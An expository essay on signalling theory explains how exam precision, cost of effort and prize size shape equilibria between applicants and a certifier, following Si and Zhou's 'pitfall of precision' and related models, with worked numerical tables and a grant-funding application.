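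If the same types had expected a standard of 5.1, they would have made less effort, and the certifier would have preferred a standard below 5.1. With the threshold held at 10.2, the expected standard matches the one the certifier prefers only at 4.5, which is the value on the curve. But the threshold would not stay at 10.2, because at a standard of 4.5 all types above about 8.6 would find it worth trying.

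## Which equilibria exist: pooling, semi-separating and separating

An equilibrium is a standard and a threshold type that each lead to the other. With ρ = 0.4 in the running example, a standard of 4.5 leads all types above 8.6 to try. A threshold of 8.6 leads to a standard of 5.2, at which only types above 9.3 try. Repeating these two steps produces smaller and smaller swings that converge to a standard of 4.87 and a threshold type of 9.01.

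At those values, 60% of applicants try, and a third of those who try are bad types, between 9.01 and 11. Type 9.01 is indifferent between trying and not trying. If it tries, it makes an effort of 7.0 and passes 80% of the time, but the disutility of that effort offsets all but 2.6 percentage points, which equals its chance of passing by luck without trying. Type 15 makes an effort of 8.2 and passes 91% of the time.

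### Nobody tries and nobody passes

The same exam has another equilibrium. Suppose applicants expect the certifier to reject every score. Then they gain nothing from effort, so they make none. Every score is only noise, so the certifier learns nothing from it. The average applicant is worth −1, so the certifier does reject every score, as applicants expected.

Si and Zhou show that this pooling equilibrium exists at every level of precision if the average applicant is not worth approving. A single applicant can't break it by working hard, because full-support noise makes any score possible without effort. The certifier believes that nobody makes an effort, so Bayes' rule requires it to attribute a high score to luck, however improbable.

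At very low precision, pooling is the only equilibrium. In the running example with normal noise, whenever ρ is below 0.167, the noise density peaks below even type 15's marginal cost of 0.067, so nobody would try at any standard.

Pooling remains the only equilibrium somewhat beyond that point. With ρ = 0.2, type 15 would try at any standard between zero and about 6.4. But the certifier's standard, which is U-shaped in the threshold type, never falls below 6.7 at that precision, so the certifier would not set a standard low enough to motivate anyone.

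### Where a semi-separating equilibrium appears

The two sides first become compatible at a precision of about 0.25. The threshold type is then close to 14, so only the best applicants try. With ρ = 0.27, types above 12.0 try in an equilibrium with a standard of 5.8. These equilibria keep all the bad types out, but they also discourage some good ones.

At a precision of about 0.298, the threshold reaches 11, the type on which the certifier breaks even. Si and Zhou define their critical precision by this event. If exactly the good types try, the certifier's curve gives a standard, and type 11 must be just willing to try at that standard. With normal noise, the condition is

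(z₁ + z₂)/(11ρ) = Φ(z₁) − Φ(−z₂),

where z₂ is the standard and z₁ is type 11's safety margin, both measured in standard deviations of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The left side is the cost of trying and the right side is the resulting increase in the chance of passing. At ρ = 0.298, z₁ is 0.73, z₂ is 1.61 and both sides are about 0.714. The standard is 5.4.

Above the critical precision, effort is rewarded reliably enough that some bad types try too, and the equilibrium is semi-separating. There is only one such equilibrium at each precision because, when the applicants' threshold is below 11, the certifier's standard falls as that threshold rises, while the threshold rises with the standard, so the two curves can cross only once.

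For thresholds above 11, both curves rise, and they can cross more than once. With ρ = 0.4, they cross at a standard of 10.3, where only about one applicant in 8,000 tries. This equilibrium is fragile because if 1% of applicants tried instead, the certifier would set the standard at 7.2, and every type above about 11.5 would then want to try.

| Precision in the running example | Equilibria |
|---|---|
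| Below about 0.25 | Pooling only |
| About 0.25 to 0.298 | Pooling, and equilibria in which only good types try |
| Above 0.298 | Pooling, the semi-separating equilibrium, and one in which very few of the highest types try |

No equilibrium in this model is fully separating, because every type that gives up makes zero effort. Full separation would require every type to try, but the certifier would then lose on average by certifying applicants who just reach the standard, so it would keep raising the standard.

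### When the average applicant is worth approving

All this assumes an unfavourable prior, meaning that the average applicant is worth zero or less. Si and Zhou relax this assumption in an appendix. Pooling still exists with a favourable prior. Nobody makes an effort and the certifier learns nothing, but it now approves everyone instead of rejecting everyone.

Whether anything else can happen depends on the average of v(θ)/θ, in which each type is weighted by its marginal cost. Suppose the running example's break-even type moves from 11 to some other value b, so that v(θ) = θ − b. The average applicant is worth 10 − b, and the weighted average is 1 − b ln(3)/10, which is zero when b is about 9.10. There are then three cases:

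- If b is 10 or more, the prior is unfavourable and the earlier results hold.
- If b is between 9.10 and 10, the certifier would approve everyone if it had no exam, but at high precision a semi-separating equilibrium also exists.
- If b is 9.10 or less, the only equilibrium at any precision is the one in which everyone passes without effort.

When b = 9.5 and the noise is very small, the certifier earns 0.5 per applicant by approving everyone. In the semi-separating equilibrium, it rejects types below about 5.5 and earns about 0.73. Every applicant prefers the pooling equilibrium, which gives them the prize at no cost.

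The standard can also be below zero in equilibrium. With b = 9.5 and ρ = 1, the certifier sets a standard of −1.58, and an applicant who makes no effort passes with probability 94%. Types above about 8.7 make a small effort to guard against bad luck, rising to 0.31 for type 15. As precision increases, these efforts shrink to zero and the equilibrium approaches the one where everyone passes without effort.

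The semi-separating equilibrium does not exist when b is 9.10 or less because the certifier is too willing to be lenient. The certifier would be indifferent only if the noise density at the standard, f_ρ(τ), exceeded the threshold type's marginal cost, 1/θ̂, but a type facing a density that high strictly prefers to try.

### The game without noise

If the certifier could observe effort exactly, the running example would have a continuum of equilibria besides pooling, one for each threshold θ̂ between 7 and 15. In each, all types above θ̂ make an effort of exactly θ̂, the rest make none, and the certifier approves only those who made the effort. The threshold type is indifferent because its effort cost, θ̂/θ̂ = 1, equals the prize. The types between 7 and 15 average 11, the break-even type, so with a threshold below 7 the certifier would lose by approving the group.

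These equilibria depend on what the certifier believes about an applicant whose effort falls a little short of θ̂. Nobody makes such an effort in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule allows any belief. The D1 refinement requires the certifier to attribute an unexpected action to the type willing to take it for the widest range of responses, which here is the type willing to take it at the lowest chance of approval.

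A type that makes no effort in equilibrium gains from switching to an effort e' below θ̂ if its chance of approval at e' exceeds e'/θ, which is smaller for higher types. A type that makes the effort θ̂ has a payoff of 1 − θ̂/θ, so it gains from switching to e' only if that chance exceeds 1 − (θ̂ − e')/θ, which is smaller for lower types. The threshold type therefore needs the lowest chance of approval to gain from switching. For example, with θ̂ = 13 and e' = 10, type 11 needs a chance of 91%, type 13 needs 77% and type 15 needs 80%.

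Under D1, the certifier must therefore believe that an applicant who falls slightly short is the threshold type. If that type is good, the certifier approves the applicant, so applicants can do less and still be approved, and the equilibrium fails. If that type is bad, the certifier can reject the applicant, and the equilibrium holds. D1 thus eliminates thresholds above 11 and leaves all those from 7 to 11. At 11 the certifier approves exactly the good types, while at 7 it also approves enough bad types to cancel out everything it gains from the good ones.

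### What survives as noise vanishes

A little noise narrows the set of equilibria much further. Si and Zhou prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, every equilibrium of the noisy game approaches either pooling or a single semi-separating outcome. In the running example, the remaining threshold is about 7.78.

To see why other thresholds fail, suppose the threshold stayed at 9 while the noise shrank. The certifier's condition is f_ρ(τ) = −R(θ̂), and for a threshold of 9 the right side is 0.024 at every precision. When the noise is tightly concentrated, its density is that high only very close to zero, so the standard τ must also be close to zero. With ρ = 10, it would be 0.32. Every applicant could then pass the exam with almost no effort, so the threshold would not stay at 9.

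The standard can remain well above zero only if −R(θ̂) approaches zero, so that the certifier has almost nothing to gain from leniency. That requires the total value of those who try, weighted by 1/θ, to approach zero. In the running example, the weighted total is proportional to

∫ (1 − 11/θ) dθ from θ̂ to 15 = (15 − θ̂) − 11 ln(15/θ̂).

This expression is zero at θ̂ = 15, where nobody tries, and at θ̂ ≈ 7.78, where 7.22 ≈ 11 × 0.656. Only these two equilibria survive. In the semi-separating equilibrium, the threshold type must be indifferent when effort makes approval nearly certain, so the standard and everyone's effort both approach 7.78.

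The number depends on the distribution of types and the certifier's payoffs, but not on the shape of the noise. If the noise is bounded, applicants reach the limiting threshold at some finite precision, because beyond that precision nobody can pass by luck alone.

Si and Zhou find that, at high precision, the certifier and the applicants both do better in the semi-separating equilibrium than in any other. In the limit, the certifier earns about 0.28 per applicant, compared with zero under pooling, and an applicant above the threshold has a payoff of 1 − 7.78/θ. They focus on this equilibrium for that reason, although a certifier and its applicants might not coordinate on it.

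Carlsson and Dasgupta had reached a related conclusion for a broader class of games in which the receiver has two actions. They prove that, under standard monotonicity conditions, at least one equilibrium passes their test, which makes it "noise-proof". They also show that every noise-proof equilibrium is "insufficiently revealing", because the receiver sometimes takes an action it would regret if it knew the sender's type. The certifier makes such mistakes in the running example. Under pooling it rejects all the good types, and with a threshold of 7.78 it approves all the bad types between 7.78 and 11, who make up about 32% of applicants.

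### Why models with two types disagree

Earlier studies of noisy signalling mostly used two types. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but their models differ in several assumptions. Jeitschko and Normann found a unique equilibrium, which is separating. In *Noisy signaling*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that separating and pooling equilibria coexist at intermediate and high noise, and that the separating equilibrium disappears at low noise if the prior is unfavourable. According to a working paper from the same project, *Noisy signaling* (2009), a pooling equilibrium always exists. In *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014) concluded that only pooling survives when noise is small.

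| Model | Types | Effort if it brought no reward | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and Zhou | Continuum | Zero for everyone | Approve or reject |
| Jeitschko and Normann | Two | Different for each type | Two actions |
| De Haan and colleagues | Two | The same for both types | Two actions |
| Bilancini and Boncinelli | Any finite number | The minimum for everyone | Usually a continuous range |

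Pooling is impossible in Jeitschko and Normann's model when scores are noisy, because the two types of worker prefer different levels of effort. A worker who prefers effort t but chooses effort a loses c(a − t)² in utility. In the numerical version, unsuitable workers prefer an effort of 40, suitable workers prefer 50, c is ½ and employment is worth 100. If both types made the same effort, the manager would ignore the score. Each worker would then return to their preferred effort, which would make the score informative again.

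The marginal cost of effort is zero at the preferred level, while a little more effort always raises the chance of passing. Both types therefore go beyond their preferred effort until

2c(a − t) = W f_σ(τ − a),

where W is the value of employment and f_σ is the density of noise with standard deviation σ. With σ = 5, this condition produces the efforts that the manager faced in the earlier examples: 42.5 and 55 when a third of workers are suitable, and 48 and 54 when two-thirds are. The rarer type always exceeds its preferred effort by more. If suitable workers are rare, for instance, the manager's standard lies closer to their effort than to the others' effort, so an extra unit is more likely to change the result for them.

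In the same model without noise, an unsuitable worker would go up to √(W/c) = 14.1 units beyond the preferred effort of 40 in return for certain employment. Suitable workers can therefore separate themselves with any effort from 54.1 to 64.1, and standard refinements select the lowest, 54.1. But when at least half of workers are suitable, the refinements select pooling at 50. An unsuitable worker who fell just short of 50 would not be employed, so unsuitable workers match the others exactly. In this case, adding noise of σ = 5 turns the pooling equilibrium into a separating one, because a unit less effort then lowers the chance of employment by at most 8 percentage points, and the unsuitable worker stops at 48.

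Jeitschko and Normann point out that in de Haan and colleagues' model, both types prefer the same effort, and the first unit beyond it has a positive marginal cost. If the receiver ignores the score, both types choose that effort, so the score is uninformative. Pooling is therefore still an equilibrium, for the same reason as in Si and Zhou's model.

Separation disappears at low noise for the same reason that most thresholds fail in the continuous model. Suppose, using Si and Zhou's costs and the payoffs of the running example, that half of applicants are type 8, worth −3, and half are type 13, worth 2. In a separating equilibrium, only type 13 tries. The certifier's condition then requires the noise density at the standard to be 0.051, whatever the precision, so the standard falls towards zero as the noise shrinks. With ρ = 0.39, the standard is 3.8 and type 8 just prefers to give up. With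 ρ = 1, the standard would be 2.0, which type 8 could pass 94% of the time at a cost of 0.44. Type 8 would then certainly try, and separation would break down.

Separation is possible in this example only when ρ is between about 0.22 and 0.40. De Haan and colleagues also found that high types who aim to separate must spend more as noise increases. Here, type 13's effort rises from 6.9 to 7.5 as ρ falls from 0.39 to 0.3, but then declines near the lower end of the range.

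When ρ is above 0.40, type 8 can neither always give up nor always try. If everyone tried, applicants at the standard would be a loss on average, so the certifier would keep raising the standard. Apart from pooling, the only remaining possibility is a mixed strategy, in which applicants of the same type choose at random whether to try. With ρ = 1, there is an equilibrium with a standard of 5.97 in which type 8 is indifferent and tries 41% of the time. This is the two-type version of the semi-separating equilibrium. With a continuum of types, nobody has to randomise, because the threshold can move until the right number of bad types try.

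A favourable prior allows a weak form of separation to persist at low noise. If 65% of applicants were type 13, then with ρ = 1 the certifier could set a standard of −1.69. Type 13 would make an effort of 0.12 and type 8 would make none, but nearly everyone would pass. The difference in effort vanishes as precision rises.

The same problem limits Jeitschko and Normann's uniqueness result. Their equations are first-order conditions, which rule out gains from small changes in effort but not from large ones. With σ = 5, neither kind of change benefits a worker. With σ = 1 and a third of workers suitable, the only solution has efforts of almost exactly 40 and 50 and a standard of about 45. An unsuitable worker could then raise effort to 47, at a cost of 24.5, for a 97% chance of gaining employment worth 100. Pooling is impossible in this model too, so any equilibrium at that noise level must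 involve mixed strategies.

Bilancini and Boncinelli let the receiver adjust its response smoothly to its belief, as an employer might adjust a wage. In their example, a sender of type 1 or 2 chooses a message m between 0 and 1 at a cost of m/t, where t is its type, and the receiver's best response is the expected type. Suppose type 1 sends 0, type 2 sends 1, the types are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The receiver's belief changes sharply when the observed message is around 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 1. Type 2 could therefore reduce its message to 0.8, which lowers its cost by 0.1, and the receiver would still observe more than 0.5 in 99.9% of cases. The same argument rules out any fixed set of positive messages once the noise is small enough, leaving only the equilibrium where everyone sends 0.

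Bilancini and Boncinelli attribute their stronger result to the receiver's continuous choice. They argue that when the receiver has only two actions, a small reduction in the signal can cause a large loss. This happens in Si and Zhou's semi-separating equilibrium. With ρ = 10, the standard is about 7.5 and the threshold type's effort is only 0.26 above it, so reducing that effort by 0.3 would lower the chance of passing from 99.6% to about 35%.

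However, having two actions is not enough, because bad types must also try. If only good types tried, the certifier would lower its standard far below their effort, and they could safely do less. When bad types try as well, applicants near the standard are worth almost nothing on average, so the standard stays close to the good types' effort.

Bilancini and Boncinelli also use a stricter test of survival than Carlsson and Dasgupta. They consider only pure strategies and require exactly the same strategies to remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently low noise level. Carlsson and Dasgupta require only that some equilibria of the noisy games converge to the equilibrium being tested. Si and Zhou's semi-separating equilibrium would fail the stricter test even with a two-action receiver, because its standard and efforts change with precision. It passes the weaker test because the standard and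 efforts converge to 7.78.

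## How precision and the cost of effort change the outcome

A certifier can often make its score more precise. A licensing board might set a longer exam, or ask several examiners to read each essay. If errors are independent across papers, averaging four papers halves the noise and so doubles ρ. Whether the board gains from this depends on how candidates react.

### More precision when behaviour is fixed

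If candidates do not react to a more precise score, having one cannot hurt the board. Blackwell showed in 1951 that one measurement is at least as useful as another, for any decision, if adding random noise to the first reproduces the second. For example, adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of √3 to normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The board could therefore add noise to the more precise score and make the same decisions it would have made with the less precise one.

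For some other kinds of noise, blurring the precise score does not exactly reproduce the imprecise one. Lehmann's (1988) criterion covers more cases. Each measurement is given its own cutoff, set so that the same share of low types would pass. One measurement is more accurate than another if fewer high types would fail under it, whatever that share is. Adda and Ottaviani (2024) use this criterion to study research grants in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, and note Lehmann's result that greater accuracy helps any decision-maker who wants to treat higher types more favourably.

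In the earlier case, strong candidates make an effort of 3 and weak ones make none. If the cutoff lets 5% of weak candidates pass, then 56% of strong candidates fail when ρ = ½, 9% fail when ρ = 1, and fewer than one in 100,000 fail when ρ = 2.

In the running example with ρ = 0.33, types above about 10.2 try, making efforts between 7.4 and 8.7, and the certifier earns 0.58 per applicant. If precision rose to 1 and nobody changed their effort, the scores of those who tried would hardly overlap with the scores of those who did not. The certifier could then earn about 0.765, close to the 0.8 it would earn by seeing types directly. But applicants do change their effort, and in equilibrium the certifier earns only 0.29 at that precision, half of what it earned with the noisier exam.

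### The certifier's payoff rises and then falls

Si and Zhou call this the "pitfall of precision". They prove that, in the semi-separating equilibrium, the certifier's payoff rises with precision just above the critical level, where exactly the good types try, and falls once precision is high enough. They do not prove that the payoff has only one peak, but it does in the running example, at a precision of about 0.32.

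| Precision ρ | Threshold type | Standard | Gain from good types approved | Loss from bad types who try | Loss from lucky passes | Certifier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.573 |
| 0.33 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 0.687 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.580 |
| 0.40 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 0.715 | 0.163 | 0.041 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.774 | 0.488 | 0.000 | 0.286 |
| No noise (limit) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.800 | 0.517 | 0.000 | 0.283 |

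At the peak, the certifier earns 73% of what it could earn if it saw types directly, compared with 35% when the exam is almost perfectly precise. Payoffs are per applicant, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

The threshold column accounts for most of the fall. Type 10, for example, is worth −1 to the certifier. With ρ = 0.33 and a standard of 5.13, it would pass 77% of the time with its best effort, for a net payoff of 0.033. Its 4.5% chance of passing by luck with no effort is worth more, so it doesn't try. If ρ rises to 0.4 and the standard stays the same, it would pass 83% of the time with its best effort, for a net payoff of 0.078. Its chance of a lucky pass drops to 2%, so it tries.

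If the standard stays unchanged, the threshold falls from 10.2 to 9.3. The certifier then lowers the standard to 4.87, because lucky passes are less of a concern, and the threshold settles at 9.0. Si and Zhou prove that greater precision always lowers the threshold in this equilibrium and always raises ρτ, the standard measured in standard deviations of the noise. An applicant who makes no effort therefore becomes less likely to pass as precision rises, even where the standard falls.

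### Lucky passes, unlucky failures and new entrants

Greater precision changes the certifier's payoff in three ways. Fewer applicants pass by luck without trying, which helps because all such applicants are bad types. Among applicants who try, fewer fail through bad luck, which helps if enough of them are good. Finally, more bad types find it worthwhile to try.

The next table splits each change in payoff into these parts. It first shows the effect of the new chances of passing, with the threshold unchanged, and then adds the effect of the new entrants.

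| Change in precision | Fewer lucky passes | Fewer unlucky failures | More bad types try | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.33 | +0.015 | +0.017 | −0.026 | +0.007 |
| 0.33 to 0.40 | +0.035 | +0.025 | −0.130 | −0.070 |
| 0.40 to 1 | +0.041 | +0.034 | −0.300 | −0.225 |
| 1 to no noise | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.000 | −0.003 |

Near the critical precision, the new entrants are types just below 11, and the certifier almost breaks even when it approves them. As the threshold falls, lower types enter and the certifier loses more on each one it approves. It loses 1 on type 10, 2 on type 9 and 3 on type 8.

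The benefits of greater precision, meanwhile, are limited. At ρ = 0.4, lucky passes cause a total loss of only 0.041, which is the most that greater precision can prevent. An entrant's chance of passing, by contrast, jumps from about 3% to 80% when the entrant switches from giving up to trying. The jump grows with precision, because those who give up become more likely to fail and those who try become more likely to pass. Si and Zhou call this an "extensive margin", meaning that applicants switch between trying and not trying instead of making slightly more effort.

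A rough calculation shows how lopsided the comparison becomes. Let L be the loss the certifier would make by approving everyone who does not try. Lucky passes cost it L(1 − F(ρτ)), which for normal noise is close to L·f(ρτ)/(ρτ) when ρτ is large. The damage still to come is the cost of approving the types between θ†, the limiting threshold of 7.78, and the current threshold. The certifier's indifference condition ties that gap to the same density, and the cost works out at roughly θ†·ρf(ρτ)·L. Dividing one by the other, the damage still to come exceeds the possible saving on lucky passes by a factor of about

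ρ²τθ†,

which is 6 when ρ = 0.4 and 45 when ρ = 1. (The exact figure at ρ = 0.4 is about 8.) Both amounts shrink towards zero, but the saving shrinks faster.

Unlucky failures need a separate argument, because their decline eventually stops helping the certifier at all. With normal noise, the chance that a trying applicant of type θ passes rises with precision at the rate

1/(ρ²θz),

where z is the applicant's safety margin in standard deviations. Because of the factor 1/θ, weaker types benefit more, since their smaller margins leave them more exposed to bad luck. At the limiting threshold, the types who try have a total value of exactly zero when weighted by 1/θ. Good types also have the larger z, which tips the balance slightly against the certifier. Protecting everyone who tried from bad luck then does a little more for the bad types than for the good ones.

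This accounts for the last row of the table. By ρ = 1, the threshold is within a millionth of its limit, so almost no one else enters, yet the payoff still falls from 0.286 to 0.283. Si and Zhou attribute the fall at high precision to the entry of bad types, which explains nearly all of the loss in the example. Entry is not the only cause, however, because in their appendix on bounded noise the certifier's payoff keeps falling after the threshold has reached its limit.

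### Errors, approval rates and applicants' payoffs

Si and Zhou prove that raising precision always reduces the certifier's wrongful rejections but increases wrongful approvals once precision is high.

| Precision ρ | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful approvals | Approval rate | Average payoff of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 4% | 37% | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 6% | 9% | 43% | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 5% | 18% | 53% | 0.14 |
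| 1 | 1% | 30% | 69% | 0.20 |
| No noise (limit) | 0% | 32% | 72% | 0.21 |

Both kinds of error are measured as shares of all applicants, 40% of whom are good types. A board that looked only at complaints from competent candidates who failed would conclude that its exam improved all the way down the table. It would miss the incompetent candidates who passed, because they have no reason to complain.

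Si and Zhou prove that making an already precise exam more precise raises the approval rate. It also raises the average applicant's payoff, after subtracting the cost of effort, if the tails of the noise are regular enough, as they are for normal and exponential noise.

Individual types differ widely from the average. The payoff of type 15, the best type, rises from 0.26 at ρ = 0.30 to 0.46 at ρ = 1. Type 6 never makes an effort and loses its only chance of passing, which was luck. At ρ = 0.4, type 8 makes no effort and has a 2.6% chance of passing by luck. At ρ = 1, it makes an effort of 7.3 and passes 94% of the time, but the cost of that effort leaves it with a net payoff of 0.025, no more than it had before. The certifier loses 3 each time it approves a type 8 applicant.

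Effort of this kind uses up most of the value of approval. The average cost of effort rises from 0.27 of a prize per applicant at ρ = 0.30 to 0.51 in the limit, but it stays between 71% and 74% of the prizes that applicants win. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) derives a constant share for a different setting, a separating equilibrium in which benefits and costs have constant elasticities. The wasted share there is β/(β + γ), where β is the elasticity of the reward for being thought a higher type and γ (the paper's σ) is the elasticity of higher types' relative cost advantage. That share is also the same for every type, whereas in the running example with ρ = 1, type 8 uses up 97% of its expected prize and type 15 uses up 53%.

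### Which applicants the score can tell apart

A more precise exam measures effort better, but it can leave the certifier less well informed about applicants' types, because applicants of different types start making nearly the same effort. Si and Zhou show that whether the certifier learns more depends on which applicants it is comparing.

The table shows the chance that type 13, a good type, scores higher on the exam than a bad type.

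| Type 13 against | ρ = 0.33 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 6 | 97% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Type 8 | 97% | 99% | 58% |
| Type 10 | 97% | 57% | 54% |

Type 6 never tries, so precision makes it easier to tell apart from type 13. Types 8 and 10 become hard to tell apart from type 13 as soon as they start trying, because they then aim almost as far above the standard as type 13 does. Further precision makes them even harder to tell apart, because the safety margins of everyone who tries, measured in standard deviations, become more alike as they grow. The margins of types 13 and 10 differ by 0.24 standard deviations when ρ = 0.4 and by 0.15 when ρ = 1.

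The certifier gets better at identifying very weak candidates and worse at identifying mediocre ones. In Lehmann's terms, the exam becomes more accurate for some pairs of types and less accurate for others, so his theorem no longer implies that one level of precision is better than another.

### The cost of effort and the size of the prize

Precision and the cost of effort both affect what applicants can gain from effort. When costs are linear, the two are interchangeable.

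Suppose every type's cost is multiplied by k, so that an effort of e costs type θ an amount ke/θ. The applicant's payoff is then

1 − F(ρ(τ − e)) − ke/θ.

Now measure effort in units of cost, writing e′ = ke, and rescale the standard in the same way, τ′ = kτ. The payoff becomes

1 − F((ρ/k)(τ′ − e′)) − e′/θ,

which is the original payoff with ρ/k in place of ρ. Multiplying every score by k does not change what the certifier can infer from it. Every equilibrium of the game with costlier effort therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the original game at the lower precision, with the same applicants trying, the same chances of passing and the same payoffs on both sides.

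A larger prize has the opposite effect. If approval is worth B to applicants instead of 1, their payoff is B times what it would be with a prize of 1 and costs divided by B. The prize therefore acts like an increase in precision from ρ to Bρ. With both changes together, applicants' behaviour depends only on the combination

Bρ/k.

A lower cost of effort can therefore reduce the certifier's payoff. In the running example with ρ = 1, tripling the cost of effort has the same effect as cutting precision to 0.33, and it doubles the certifier's payoff from 0.29 to 0.58. The standard falls from 5.8 to 1.7 on the original scale because points are much harder to earn. The average applicant's payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Coaching that brought everyone's cost of effort back down to its original level would reverse these changes, and so would tripling the income from a licence.

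Below the peak, lowering the cost of effort can help the certifier. An exam can fail because this cost is too high, as well as because it is too low. With ρ = 0.2, only the pooling equilibrium exists, and the certifier earns nothing. Halving the cost of effort or doubling the prize would make it possible to earn 0.51.

With the convex cost ke²/(2θ), the same substitution works if effort is rescaled by √k, so quadrupling k is equivalent to halving precision. It fails when effort comes in a single lump, because the lump's size cannot be rescaled.

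Changing costs for only some types has a different effect from changing them for everyone. The difference is clearest in the limit as noise vanishes, where a uniform change has no effect. Halving the marginal cost of effort for good types alone raises the limiting threshold from 7.8 to about 8.65 and the certifier's payoff from 0.28 to 0.52. Good types now aim further above the standard, so borderline scores come disproportionately from bad types. The certifier responds by raising the threshold, which deters some bad types.

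The certifier's payoff falls as the differences in cost between types narrow. Suppose marginal cost falls with √θ instead of θ, so that type 15's advantage over type 5 is 1.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The limiting threshold is then about 7.4, and the payoff is 0.17. As the costs of all types become equal, the threshold approaches 7 and the payoff approaches zero. The effect of a coaching course therefore depends on who benefits most. A course that helps everyone in proportion makes the exam less useful, but this loss disappears as the noise becomes negligible. If the course helps weak candidates more than strong ones, some of the loss remains even then.

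### How far the result extends

The fall in the certifier's payoff does not depend on linear costs. Si and Zhou find the same rise and fall in simulations with the convex cost e²/(2θ). They also prove that the payoff falls with a favourable prior if the average of v(θ)/θ is negative.

When effort is all-or-nothing, the outcome depends on its cost. As precision rises, anyone who tries becomes nearly certain to pass, so everyone whose cost is below the prize of 1 tries. In Si and Zhou's version, the cost is 8/θ, so types above 8 try. These include bad types, and greater precision eventually lowers the certifier's payoff. If the cost were 11/θ, only good types would ever be willing to try, and the certifier's payoff would approach the full 0.8.

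Si and Zhou also give an example in which precision never hurts. An applicant's type θ is now normally distributed with variance ω², and is also the effort that the applicant would make without any reward. Departing from it costs ½(e − θ)². The reward is not approval but reputation, which is the market's estimate of θ after it sees the score. In equilibrium, each extra unit of effort raises the applicant's expected reputation by

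k = ω²/(ω² + 1/ρ²),

and everyone makes an effort of θ + k. (This k has nothing to do with the cost multiplier above.) With ω = 1, for instance, k is 0.5 when ρ = 1 and 0.8 when ρ = 2, so greater precision does induce more effort. But everyone adds the same amount, and the market simply subtracts it. The only lasting effect of the precision is a better estimate of θ.

The comparison supports Si and Zhou's view that stronger incentives are harmless in themselves, and that the harm in their model comes from applicants who switch from not trying to trying. But the example differs from the main model in several ways. Its rewards are smooth, and its types differ in their natural effort instead of in the cost of extra effort. The second difference is why the market can cancel out everyone's extra effort so neatly.

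In Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), agents differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. When the stakes are higher or the signal is easier to manipulate, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

A formula from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) makes the mechanism visible. An agent with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses

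x = η + mβγ,

where β is how strongly the reward depends on x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. If η and γ are independent and equally variable, natural actions account for 80% of the variation in x when mβ = ½, for 50% when mβ = 1, and for only 20% when mβ = 2. As in the certification model, the stakes and the ease of manipulation enter as a single combination, and more of either can hurt the observer.

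Nobody here switches between trying and not trying, so a jump in effort is only one of the ways stronger incentives can spoil a measurement. Frankel and Kartik point out that manipulation need not destroy any information when types differ in a single dimension, there is no noise and the reward can take any value, because higher types can then separate themselves fully. Information is lost in their model because agents differ in two dimensions, and in Si and Zhou's because applicants face a yes-or-no decision.

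### When noise attracts applicants

In the certification model, noise discourages people from trying. Adda and Ottaviani find the opposite for research grants, where fields with noisier evaluation attract more applications. The results differ because researchers in the grant model can't improve their score by working harder on the application. Applying takes a fixed amount of money and time, and the evaluator then sees the researcher's merit plus noise.

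For a given standard, more noise can raise or lower the number of applications. Suppose the noise is symmetric. If the cost of applying is less than half the value of a grant, the marginal applicant has a less than even chance of success and merit below the standard. This applicant succeeds only if the noise is favorable, so more noise improves the chance of success and draws more applications. If the cost is more than half the value, the marginal applicant's merit is above the standard, and more noise reduces both the chance of success and the number of applications.

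Suppose a grant is worth five times the cost of applying, so a researcher who is indifferent about applying has a 20% chance of winning, and the noise is normally distributed. A researcher whose merit is one unit higher wins 88% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of ½, 56% of the time if it is 1, and 37% of the time if it is 2. If the same people applied, a noisier panel would award fewer grants than its budget allows. To spend a fixed budget, it must lower its standard, which draws in weaker applicants.

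Precision does no harm in this version, because with perfect evaluation and a fixed budget, exactly the best researchers apply and all of them win. But some funders and universities award prizes to a fixed fraction of applicants. Suppose the fraction is 30% and evaluation is perfect. The bottom 70% of potential applicants know they will lose, so they don't apply. Only 30% of those who remain can now win, so most of them drop out too, and this continues until nobody applies. Too much precision again ruins the selection, this time because it drives good applicants away rather than attracting bad ones.

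Adda and Ottaviani tested their prediction on the European Research Council, which changed its budget rule in 2014. Each panel's share of the money had depended on its share of applications within one of three broad domains. The new rule used its share of applications across all three, so more applications in one field could reduce the money for any other. Adda and Ottaviani used reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway to measure how noisy evaluation was in each field, and found more noise in the social and applied sciences. After the reform, a one-standard-deviation increase in a field's noise raised its applications and budget share by about 0.4 standard deviations. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, and funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

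The estimate relies on fields having similar relative noise in Norway and at the European council. It also covers only the decision to apply, not how hard applicants work on their proposals, and a real grant application involves both. Noise should attract people when most of the effort goes into applying at all, and discourage them when most of it goes into raising the score.

### Two groups that differ only in precision

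An exam may measure some groups more precisely than others. For example, the scores of candidates who take it in a second language may depend more on which words happen to come up. Si and Zhou consider two groups with the same distribution of types, where the certifier knows how precisely the exam measures each group and sets a separate standard for each.

Let group A have a precision of 1 and group B a precision of 0.4 in the running example.

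| | Group A (ρ = 1) | Group B (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 53% |
| Good types rejected, as a share of good types | 4% | 12% |
| Bad types, as a share of those approved | 44% | 33% |
| Average payoff of applicants | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Certifier's payoff per applicant | 0.29 | 0.51 |

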